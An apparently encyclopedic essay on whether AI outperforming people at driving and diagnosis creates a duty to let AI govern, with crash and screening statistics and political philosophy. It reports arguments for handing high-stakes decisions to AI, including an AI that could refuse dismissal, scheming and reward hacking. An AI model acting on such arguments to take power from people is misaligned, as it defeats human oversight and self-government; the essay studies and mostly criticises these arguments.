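# Does AI superiority in tasks such as driving and diagnosis create a duty to let AI govern?

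## What is the argument from safer driving and better diagnosis to rule by AI?

In political philosophy and AI ethics, the argument for rule by AI starts from tasks at which AI systems outperform people, or may soon do so, such as driving or identifying a disease from a scan. Its conclusion is that if an AI would also govern better than people do, people ought to let it govern.

The idea that those with the most knowledge should rule is much older than computers. Plato wanted philosophers to rule because they knew what was good for the city. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this idea guardianship and argued against it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) recounts Dahl's objection that no identifiable group of people has ever shown the competence guardians would need. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might have the necessary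 knowledge. Rost thinks this raises a question Dahl didn't need to answer, which is whether the problem with guardians was only human weakness or lies in government itself.

A bounded task has an agreed goal, a limited scope and countable outcomes. Governance means making decisions that bind everyone in a society, including which goals it should pursue. Ceding rule to an AI means giving it the final say over those decisions, whether by law or only in practice.

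### The argument step by step

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Where an AI performs a task markedly better than people, and errors in the task harm others, the people in charge ought to let the AI decide.
2. Governing is a task of this kind.
3. An AI governs better than people do, or one day will.
4. So people ought to cede rule to that AI.

The strongest support for Premise 1 comes from driving. In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey argue that when two means to the same end are equally available and about equally effective and costly, a person must not use the one that puts others at significantly higher risk of death or injury, whatever the end. This principle would forbid driving by hand once self-driving cars meet those conditions and are significantly safer for others. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings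 are like drunk robots*, reach the same conclusion and want the law to prohibit driving by hand.

For diagnosis, Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that doctors will have a prima facie obligation, one that holds unless something weightier overrides it, to align their verdicts with those of an AI that outperforms them. This premise is disputed even within medicine. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* contends that a doctor who doesn't defer to such an AI is not automatically negligent, because the legal test is what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on.

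Two features of the driving principle matter when it is applied to politics. It compares means to an end that the traveller has already chosen, and it applies only where the safer means costs about the same. Bhargava and Berkey count anything that sets back a person's interests as a cost, even if no money is involved. If citizens have an interest in governing themselves, then losing self-government is a cost of AI rule, and possibly a large one. Premise 1 omits the condition about cost. A defender of the argument therefore needs either a stronger principle than the one used against human driving, or some reason to think that citizens lose little by giving up the final say.

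Some public decisions lie between driving and governing, which makes premise 2 less odd than it first looks. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) lists bail alongside diagnosis as a decision that people might delegate. Algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges, much as AI systems can make better diagnoses than many doctors. The paper also discusses American administrative law, under which Congress authorises expert agencies to make rules and decide cases. A defender of premise 2 can fairly point out that democracies already do much of their governing this way. But these agencies pursue objectives that Congress has specified, and premise 2 also has to cover the choice of objectives.

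### Which premise each objection attacks

Critics point to four differences between governing and bounded tasks. One is that the goals of governing are contested, which counts against premise 2. A doctor and a patient both want a correct diagnosis, but citizens disagree about what government should try to achieve, so "governs better" may have no single meaning by which to compare two rulers.

Political decisions lack ground truth, meaning an independently established right answer to score them against. If this is because political questions have no right answers, it counts against premise 2. If they have right answers that nobody can check, it counts against premise 3 instead, because no one could show that the AI finds those answers more often.

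Slow feedback is a problem only for premise 3. The effects of a pension reform may take forty years to appear, and no one can observe what would have happened without it.

Preference shaping means changing what people want, deliberately or as a side effect of a decision. It also weakens premise 3, because a government's schools and laws help form the preferences by which citizens later judge it. Citizens could therefore come to judge a ruler more favorably even if the ruler served no one better.

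None of these differences affects premise 1, which could be true even if governing is nothing like driving. The objection to that premise comes from the philosopher David Estlund, who calls the step from knowing better to having the right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". Rost adopts this objection, arguing that even if an agent demonstrably produces better policy, that doesn't settle whether it may govern. The objection applies equally to a perfect AI and a clever civil servant.

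### Lechterman's instrumentalist

The conclusion has defenders and some public appeal. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman reports a 2021 survey by researchers at IE University, in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was more than 75 per cent in China, but 40 per cent among Americans and 31 per cent among Britons. Respondents may have been expressing disgust with politicians as much as trust in AI, and the researchers did not ask them whether there is a duty to let AI govern.

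Lechterman's own analysis, in the 2024 chapter *The Perfect Politician*, introduces the duty to let AI govern. Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI ruler that has read everything in digital form and follows its own judgment about justice and the common good. It would know what citizens prefer and decide for itself which preferences deserve weight. In the wider sense, algocracy is any rule in which algorithms make public decisions or effectively determine them, well or badly.

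Lechterman uses the example against instrumentalism, the view that democracy is justified only by the quality of its results. He writes that if engineers overcame the known defects of AI, such as bias and vulnerability to hacking, a consistent instrumentalist would have to admit that delegating political decisions to the algocrat "would become a moral obligation".

That is true of instrumentalists who think a society must adopt whichever system gives the best results. Others hold only that democracy is acceptable because its results are good enough, and they could reject rule by AI without contradicting themselves. But if democracy lets people die whom an AI government would save, they have to explain why good enough results are acceptable in government but not in driving. They might reply that Lechterman's own list of good results includes realising the preferences of the governed, which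 an AI ruler fails to do if people want to rule themselves.

Lechterman does not himself recommend AI rule. He considers the objection that democracy expresses the equality of citizens, because unequal power marks some people as inferior to others. He doubts that this rules out government by an algocrat, since it would not live among people as a member of society or claim the privileges of office. He takes more seriously the objection that people would feel alienated from a world they had no part in making, but he is unsure how much that weighs against a large reduction in injustice. He leaves readers to either accept that democracy may become obsolete or find better arguments for it.

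*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* argues along similar lines but reaches a firmer conclusion. Epistocracy is rule by those who know more or decide more accurately. The term describes why someone rules, while algocracy describes what rules, so restricting the vote to well-informed citizens would be epistocracy without algorithms. According to the paper, the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply when the ruler is an AI. It then offers a new objection, that every form of epistocracy gives a people too little opportunity to build a record of moral achievement together.

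### The case for handing off

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, June 2026) is a longer and warmer defence. It argues that the best future is one in which AIs make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian blogger and former visiting scholar at Forethought, which published the essay in its newsletter.

He gives three reasons. The first is virtue, because evolution built humans without regard to morality, while designers can build AIs with moral aims in view, and he sees no obvious limit to how scrupulous or compassionate such systems could become. The second is competence at hard practical questions, such as how to divide the resources of space or contain new weapons. The third is speed, since rapid technological change may require decisions faster than any person can make them. A worry about moral error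 underlies all three. Past societies committed grave wrongs without recognising them, and Adelstein thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. His main candidates for our blind spots are the suffering of wild animals and the treatment of future digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers.

The thesis is conditional, and a reader who misses this will argue with the wrong claim. Before any large handoff, Adelstein asks for six things:

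- **Alignment:** strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming, from their behaviour when they could have misbehaved or from inspection of their inner workings.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** a genuine interest in moral truth and skill at finding it.
- **No lock-in:** willingness to revise their values as new evidence comes in.
- **Coherence:** stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which he says current AIs lack.
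- **Intelligence:** enough for the decisions in question, and immense superiority before most decisions pass to them.
- **Testing:** a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make the high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

So the failings of present systems are not an objection to his argument. Someone could accept the whole essay and still oppose giving an AI any political power this year.

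In reply to the objection that handoff would disenfranchise people, he argues that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer treatment must have a democratic say in which treatments to develop, and that most voters know little about what they vote on. He admits that he cannot do justice to the literature on democracy and says only that he finds it plausible that participation has instrumental value. He also argues that if digital minds will one day vastly outnumber humans, and AIs would treat them better than humans would, the gain to those minds outweighs the loss of human votes.

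The cancer comparison works for choosing between treatments, because everyone wants the patient cured. But setting a health budget also means deciding how much to spend on cancer rather than on dementia care or roads, and people don't need to know oncology to have a legitimate view on that. Adelstein's argument against a human veto has the same limit. He writes that letting people veto a wiser AI would be like letting an amateur overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but chess has rules that settle who won. Both comparisons assume premise 2. This would not much trouble Adelstein, since he thinks that moral questions either have true answers or at least allow a reasonable compromise that a very capable AI could work out. That is a substantive claim about ethics, and the comparisons don't support it.

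The company test has a related difficulty. A firm has accounts and a fairly settled purpose, so running one well is close to a bounded task. Adelstein's condition of philosophical aptitude has to cover whatever else governing requires. He proposes to check this aptitude with benchmarks and by asking professional philosophers whether the AI surpasses the best of them. Forethought's summary of a podcast discussion with him includes the objection that people might not recognise superhuman philosophy, because it is hard to evaluate work beyond one's own level.

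### What people would hand over

"Letting the AI decide" can mean several things, only some of which amount to ceding rule. An AI can give advice and leave the decision to the person who asked. People can also delegate a task to an AI, which then acts on its own within goals and limits that someone else has set and can withdraw. AI forecasters have recently distinguished two larger steps. In a decision-handoff, AI systems make the important decisions autonomously, or a human official stays formally in charge but approves whatever the systems propose. In a trust-handoff, people put AI systems in a position to ruin them and rely on the systems not to do so.

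Someone can hand over decisions without handing over much trust, or the reverse. A programmer who lets an AI write most of her code may still decide what the program does, but she is trusting the AI not to plant a weakness that she would never notice. A charity's board that hires an honest chief executive, whom it can dismiss, hands over many decisions but little trust. The board's risk is that the executive sincerely wants different things and takes the charity in a direction the board never intended. Decisions and trust are harder to separate in a state, because an AI that directs the police and the courts could refuse to be dismissed.

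The argument's conclusion requires decision-handoff over collective matters, while a milder version requires only that governments consult a proven AI and take its suggestions seriously. In practice, the milder version may lead to the stronger one. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on AI tools for detecting skin cancer, describes how this could happen in a clinic, where doctors who come to think of the AI as an expert guide find it hard to justify ignoring its advice. They have then moved from taking advice to deference, which is acting on another's judgment because it is theirs, without first being convinced by the reasons. A minister with an excellent AI adviser could make the same move, one decision at a time, without parliament ever voting on it.

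Adelstein is open to several routes to AI rule. He thinks one of the more promising is to give political rights to digital minds, which would eventually outnumber and outvote humans. This route does not need premise 1, because the digital minds would hold power as equals with votes, and their superior performance would be irrelevant. He also wants an early handoff to be reversible through a legal process that lets humans take back control. If people could still use that process in practice, the arrangement would look more like delegation than like ceding rule.

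### No duty to cede, and a duty not to cede

If one of the premises is false, the argument does not establish a duty to cede rule, but ceding rule would not necessarily be wrong. A person has no duty to give a kidney to a stranger but does nothing wrong by giving one. Likewise, a society might be free to choose AI rule, perhaps by referendum, without having a duty to do so.

Showing that it is wrong to cede political power to AI requires a separate argument. One possible argument is that a majority has no right to give away the political power of those who voted against doing so, or of people not yet born. Rost draws another from the republican philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that power is used kindly. On that view, even a benevolent AI dominates the people it governs if they cannot effectively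 contest what it does.

The driving case makes it easy to miss the distinction between being permitted to use AI and being obliged to. Sparrow and Howard say that selling driverless cars is unethical as long as they are less safe than human drivers, and that driving by hand should be illegal once they are safer. They judge both options by the risk to third parties, so the duty reverses when driverless cars become safer, and there is hardly any range in which people may choose either. If anything besides results matters in government, there is such a range, in which an AI could govern somewhat better than people do and people could still be free to accept or reject it. An instrumentalist who insists on the best results has to deny that this range exists, which is why Lechterman can argue that such an instrumentalist is obliged to let AI govern if it would do so better.

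## How do we know that an AI drives or diagnoses better than people?

Premise 1 applies only where an AI performs a task much better than people. In driving and diagnosis, researchers can test this by picking an outcome, counting how often it happens with the AI and with people working in similar conditions, and calculating whether chance could explain the difference.

### Crashes per million miles

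For driving, the basic measure is the number of crashes per million miles. The largest body of data comes from Waymo, the American company that began as Google's self-driving car project. By the end of June 2026 its robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo publishes their crash rates by severity, next to an estimate for human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
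|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about three instead of 58.

Waymo's crash figures are mostly direct counts, because federal rules require operators to report any crash in which someone is hurt or an airbag fires. The human crash rate used for comparison is an estimate. Waymo calculates it from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. It then raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury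 crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police. Without this last correction, Waymo's injury-crash rate would be about 74 per cent lower than the human rate, rather than 82 per cent lower.

Crash rates for AI and human drivers also have to use the same units. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles is as safe as they are, but looks twice as dangerous when compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers.

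*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed version of this comparison that covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. Waymo's newer figures, which follow the same method, include 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. The advantage is much smaller in front-to-rear collisions, at 88 against 169. The pedestrian figures matter most for the ethical argument against human driving, because that argument concerns risk to others. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, against an expected 93 for human drivers.

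### A check by outsiders

All of these numbers come from the company that sells the rides. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has published a separate analysis as a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It examines incident reports that operators of driverless cars filed with the government from July 2021 to December 2024. The researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company branding. They concluded that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22 per cent of the 736 incidents.

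Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years. Waymo's rate was therefore 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Roughly, the data fit any true ratio inside that range and fit poorly with one outside it. For crashes with cyclists, Teoh and colleagues had only three Waymo cases, and the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. That range includes 1, which would mean equal crash rates, so the data do not show whether Waymo or human drivers are safer around cyclists. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 3 per cent higher in Austin, where its cars had driven little.

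Waymo is safer than human drivers in both analyses, but their human baselines differ widely. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of this gap. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because Waymo gives extra weight to the streets its cars use, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area. Waymo has fewer injury crashes on either baseline, by 90 per cent on its own and by about 76 per cent on theirs, so we can be more confident that its cars are safer than about how much safer they are.

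Teoh and colleagues still had to take the mileage from Waymo, the only operator that publishes enough of it, and their result covers only Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. Across all operators, the share of driverless-car crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share for human drivers. In the more severe rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, while human drivers did both equally often. These differences suggest that driverless cars crash in different ways from human drivers, but they cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

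Jang also measured a bias in favour of driverless cars. About half of those that crashed were empty, so they had nobody inside to injure. Driverless crashes are less likely than human ones to injure someone, but counting only occupied cars shrinks that gap by about 42 per cent. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes are down by as much as injury crashes. That is a good reply about the frequency of serious collisions, but the injury figures still make driverless cars look somewhat safer than they are.

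### Deaths, and drivers who are better than average

Fatal crashes are too rare for a direct comparison so far. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one for every 45 million miles. At that rate, the 50 million Waymo miles in their study would include about one fatal crash on average, and none about a third of the time, so finding none is weak evidence that Waymo is safer. Even over 271 million miles, the expected number is only about six, and a driver no safer than the human average would have three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time.

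Waymo acknowledges that its cars have driven too few miles to analyse deaths separately, and it counts them together with serious injuries. For evidence on deaths, it cites its own simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver, but simulated results cannot replace a count of actual deaths on the road.

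The human baseline also includes people who drive drunk, distracted or aggressively. As Teoh and colleagues point out, it measures how people drive on average, not how well a person could drive. A city deciding whether to license robotaxis may reasonably want the average, since its choice affects traffic as a whole. But a sober, careful person who asks whether she must give up driving needs a comparison with drivers like herself. The published rates don't provide one, because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The closest comparison is in an insurance study cited by Waymo, which covers 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90 per cent fewer than the newest ones. The age of people's cars therefore explains little of the difference, but how much drink and distraction explain is still unknown.

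### Scoring a diagnosis

To score a diagnosis, researchers first need to know what the patient really had. They take this from a reference standard, the best method available for settling the question. It may be a biopsy, a period of follow-up in which hidden disease should show itself, or the joint opinion of an expert panel. They then calculate two proportions:

- Sensitivity = people with the disease whom the test flags ÷ all people with the disease
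- Specificity = people without the disease whom the test clears ÷ all people without it

Researchers need to measure both sensitivity, the share of sick people a test detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears, because most people who go for screening are healthy. If 8 women in 1,000 have breast cancer, an AI that calls every woman healthy is right 99.2 per cent of the time but has a sensitivity of zero.

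Some of the most striking results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases with known answers. For *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into puzzles. The diagnostician starts with a short summary and must ask questions or order tests to get each further finding. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors who propose and challenge diagnoses. It reached the published diagnosis in about 80 per cent of cases, while a group of practising physicians averaged 20 per cent.

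The physicians had to work without the colleagues, reference books and search engines that a doctor would normally consult about a puzzling case. The benchmark also included no healthy people, so it could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who had none.

### The Swedish screening trial

A randomised trial on ordinary patients avoids both problems. The largest such test of AI in breast screening is MASAI, a Swedish trial reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, all with the software's findings as support.

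The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. According to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women and found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 in the AI group, against 1.76 in the double-reading group. They designed the trial to test whether AI support was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, and found that it was. An expert panel notes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the 12 per cent drop in interval cancers was not statistically significant.

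The clearer gain was in sensitivity, which epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* reports as 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, at the same specificity of 98.5 per cent. With AI, radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do.

Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other. Adding the interval cancers brings the totals to about 8.0 and 6.8, which gives the AI group a sensitivity of roughly 80 per cent (6.4 out of 8.0). But the researchers had assigned the women at random, so both groups should have started with nearly the same number of tumours. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, while interval cancers were only 0.2 per 1,000 lower. Unless chance produced the difference, most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within two years.

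Some of the additional cancers would have turned up at a later screening, and finding those early may save lives. Others may be cases of overdiagnosis, in which doctors find and treat a cancer that would never have harmed the patient. Both kinds raise the sensitivity score. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is a reasonable inference, but some of these tumours might still never have caused symptoms, and only longer follow-up can show how many.

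MASAI also compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. It did not test giving the AI the final say or compare doctors who follow the software with doctors who overrule it. Bjerring and Busch's obligation for doctors to align with an AI that outperforms them needs evidence about the AI's own verdicts, and the trial provides that only indirectly. Waymo's record also doesn't show the AI working entirely alone, because its cars can contact a human agent for help in unusual situations.

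### Uncertain answers and chosen thresholds

A confirmed cancer doesn't always settle whether someone made a mistake. An interval cancer, one found between screenings, may have been visible on the earlier mammogram or may have grown afterwards. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, by Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), radiologists reviewed 119 such cases from a Swiss programme and judged that 31 per cent had shown visible signs. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a panel classified 8 of 46 cases as missed, 19 as truly negative and 19 as having minimal signs, a category between the two. These reviewers had the advantage of knowing that every woman had later developed cancer.

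The choice of standard can also change which system looks better. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares an older and a newer version of one program on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1 per cent for the older one. It did no better on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, giving that score to 44.5 per cent of them, compared with 45.0 per cent for the older version. Radiologists had already found the screen-detected cancers, so part of the improvement may be closer agreement with radiologists rather than better detection of the cancers they miss.

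Diagnostic programs also involve a trade-off between missed disease and false alarms. In breast screening, a program usually produces a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before a woman is called back. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also calls back more healthy women. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, names anxiety and unnecessary invasive procedures as harms of false alarms. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, says that AI generally has higher sensitivity than radiologists but slightly lower specificity. Whether such a program is better depends on how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer, and data on how often they occur can't settle that.

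This difficulty mostly doesn't arise in MASAI, because sensitivity rose and specificity stayed the same. Nobody has to weigh one measure against another when a method is better on one and at least as good on the rest, but public policy choices are rarely like that.

### When "better" has a clear meaning

The comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers, and between radiologists with and without AI, depend on five conditions:

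1. People agree on the outcome, such as fewer injuries or the detection of dangerous cancers.
2. There are many similar cases, so that luck averages out.
3. Results arrive promptly. A crash is obvious at once and an interval cancer within about two years, whereas some policies take decades to show their effects.
4. There is a human baseline, meaning a record of how well people do the same task in comparable conditions.
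5. The system cannot alter its own score.

Neither driving nor diagnosis fully meets all five conditions. In diagnosis, overdiagnosis and the choice of threshold make it harder to agree on what counts as a good outcome. In driving, there are too few fatal crashes for a reliable comparison. Even the injury crashes are less alike than they seem, because Waymo pools data from every release of its software, and each release drives slightly differently. The human baseline for San Francisco also varies fivefold depending on the method used to estimate it.

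The condition about the score holds quite well for the machines themselves, since a car cannot undo an injury, but less well for the companies that run them. These companies write the incident descriptions that outside researchers rely on, and Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all of the descriptions had some text blacked out. Jang used a language model to work out from the descriptions which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of these from the companies' wording. This can happen without anyone lying, because the companies have an interest in the score and choose how to describe each crash.

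Researchers can measure these defects and partly correct them. They know which crashes went unreported, or at least roughly how many, and they can redo the analysis without empty cars. If the conditions failed altogether, they would have nothing to correct.

### Answers that a program can check

The conditions that let researchers measure an AI's performance also help developers improve it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The method works best when a program can do the scoring, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution to a mathematics problem, running code against a set of tests, or passing a proof to software that accepts only valid steps. AI researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The checks are quick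 and consistent, so a model can train on an enormous number of problems without a person marking its work.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was an early public demonstration. The company's researchers trained a language model by reinforcement learning with simple automatic checks, mainly on whether its answers were correct. Its score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The researchers avoided using another neural network as the judge for this training, because a model can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses and get high scores for bad answers. The fifth condition applies here too. A check against a fixed answer is hard to game, but automatic tests can still be gamed if they are incomplete, as when a program passes every test and then fails on an input they left out.

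Performance in driving and diagnosis is harder to check than an answer in mathematics, but it can be checked. A simulator can register a collision, and years of screening records show which women turned out to have cancer. No program can check the answer to a question such as whether a tax is fair, so developers have to rely on people's opinions or other models' ratings.

This affects how strongly AI's successes support premise 3, that an AI governs better than people do or one day will. The tasks at which AI has demonstrably overtaken people are mostly ones where success is easy to check, and many are also easy to train an AI on, so they are a skewed sample of what people do. More successes at such tasks do little to show that the skills carry over to tasks that are harder to check. They may carry over, and a model that reasons well about proofs may also reason better about pensions.

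## Do political decisions have correct answers?

A question can have a right answer even if nobody can check it. An exact number of people were alive on the day Julius Caesar died, but no one will ever know it. Political questions, such as whether a tax is fair, might be like that. Or they might have no right answers, which would defeat premise 2, that governing is the kind of task an AI can do markedly better than people.

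### Three questions in one vote

Making a single political decision usually means answering several kinds of questions. Suppose a city council is deciding whether to lower the speed limit on residential streets from 30 to 20 miles an hour.

A council deciding whether to lower a speed limit needs to know how many deaths and injuries the change will prevent, how much longer journeys will take, and whether drivers will obey. An answer is correct if it matches the difference between what would happen with the lower limit and without it, which is a matter of fact even if it is hard to discover.

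The council also has to trade off goods. Suppose the lower limit would save one life a year but add 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, to residents' total travel time. The council can't learn from a forecast whether that is worth it. If one answer is correct, it could be because of a moral truth about how much time a life is worth, or because of the value the city already puts on lives when it pays for ambulances. It may also be that nothing beyond the vote itself makes an answer correct.

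The trade-off rests on a question about what kind of place the city should be. It could be a place where children play in the street and neighbours know each other, or one where people get around quickly and keep to themselves. Both are decent ways to live, so this is where it is hardest to say what would make an answer correct. Perhaps the city makes an answer correct by choosing it, much as a woman who could have been happy as a nurse or a carpenter may make nursing right for her partly by choosing it.

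Real debates mix the three kinds of question. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, asks whether an accurate prediction about welfare policy would be about which bill will most reduce poverty or which will most reduce fraud. Each question has an answer, but choosing between them isn't a prediction. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters have systematically mistaken views on economic policy, using the consensus of economists as his standard. Schwartzberg responds that economists disagree among themselves about how to weigh the values involved, so a voter who rejects their advice isn't necessarily ignorant. A voter who rejected the advice of an AI that learned economic policy from experts wouldn't necessarily be ignorant either, since the AI would absorb the experts' priorities along with their facts.

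The answers to some political questions depend on what people want. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the example of where to build a ballpark. He thought that moral issues such as rights, by contrast, have right answers whatever the majority prefers.

### The case for correct answers

Philosophers who think political decisions can be correct usually appeal to a procedure-independent standard. Estlund (1997), in *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, defines this as a standard that is logically independent of the procedure that actually produced the decision. In a criminal trial, for example, whether the defendant committed the crime doesn't depend on the verdict, so a jury can convict an innocent person. A raffle has no such standard, because the winner is whoever holds the ticket drawn, and a fair draw cannot pick the wrong person. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* says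 that the standard account of epistemic democracy treats legislation like the trial, in that a correct decision exists whatever the actual process produces, and values democracy for its tendency to find that decision.

The standard for a correct decision can still refer to an imaginary procedure. *The epistemic value of the democratic process* (2008) attributes such a theory to the philosopher Joshua Cohen, in which the right decision is roughly the one that ideal democratic citizens would agree on. A real parliament can be wrong under this theory because it can decide differently from those citizens.

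Cohen gave epistemic democracy its classic statement in 1986. Schwartzberg reports that it has three elements. First, there is a standard of justice or the common good that doesn't depend on current opinion or the results of votes. Second, a vote expresses a belief about which policy meets that standard, not a personal preference. Third, people adjust their beliefs partly in response to what others believe. On this view, a councillor who votes for the 20-mile limit is making a claim that could be mistaken, and if most of her colleagues vote the other way, she has some reason to reconsider. Cohen took his standard from the political philosopher John Rawls: equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and economic inequalities only where they benefit the worst off.

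The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses the term "political cognitivism" for the view that at least some political questions have right answers and that people can know them, at least approximately. This view doesn't require moral truths that hold everywhere, because the standard for a right answer may depend on the values of a particular community.

A common argument that political decisions have correct answers is that anyone who denies this cannot call any law a mistake. She can say that a law failed to achieve its purpose, that someone rigged the vote or that she dislikes the result. But if a majority in a fair vote once barred women from the professions, she cannot say that it decided wrongly. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, means by moral truth only that if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. Few people think that nothing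 is just or unjust, so few can reject moral truth in this sense.

The argument succeeds, but it proves less than a defender of AI rule needs. Some answers can be wrong without there being a single right one. A limit of 100 miles an hour outside a school is a mistake, while 20 and 25 may both be fine. People who think moral claims only express attitudes can also accept truth in this minimal sense, since they can still sincerely assert that discrimination is unjust. So the argument doesn't show that there is a fact for an AI to detect more reliably than people do. Estlund would reply that we all think some people's political judgment is much worse than others', which is hard to explain if there is nothing to judge well or badly.

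Estlund also offers a benchmark that avoids most of the controversy, which he calls primary bads. These are disasters such as famine and genocide that people want to avoid even if they disagree about almost everything else. On his theory, a standard belongs in politics because it is widely acceptable, and he leaves aside whether it is the deepest moral truth. The standard doesn't have to be acceptable to everyone, so people who believe that their race has a right to rule others, for example, have no veto.

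The argument for AI rule is strongest when it rests on preventing primary bads, such as famine and genocide. If an AI government reliably prevented famines that human governments allow, it would be better by a standard that nearly everyone accepts, even if they disagree about the nature of morality. But most legislation in a stable country has little to do with such disasters, and the standard cannot rank two governments that both avoid them. Preventing one disaster can also increase the risk of another. A state with enough power to stop any epidemic or civil war may also have enough to commit genocide, and the standard doesn't determine which risk to accept.

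### What the critics deny

Some people deny that political decisions have correct answers because they fear that whoever knew those answers best would be entitled to rule. Estlund calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy. He argues that knowing best doesn't entitle anyone to rule, so people can accept political truth without accepting rule by experts. The best-known critics of truth in politics mostly have other objections, and several don't deny that the truth exists.

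The political theorist Hannah Arendt wrote that from the viewpoint of politics "truth has a despotic character". As Estlund explains it, she worried that a truth leaves nothing to debate, and she took debate to be the essence of political life. She ultimately accepted that facts limit politics. The fact that Germany invaded Belgium in August 1914, for example, is not open to negotiation. But she thought that people should offer claims about justice or human equality as opinions and try to persuade one another. In the speed limit case, this would allow an AI to correct the council's casualty figures but not to announce how many hours a life is worth, even if the announcement were true. Arendt's objection therefore counts against premise 1, the step from better decisions to letting the AI decide, but not against premise 2.

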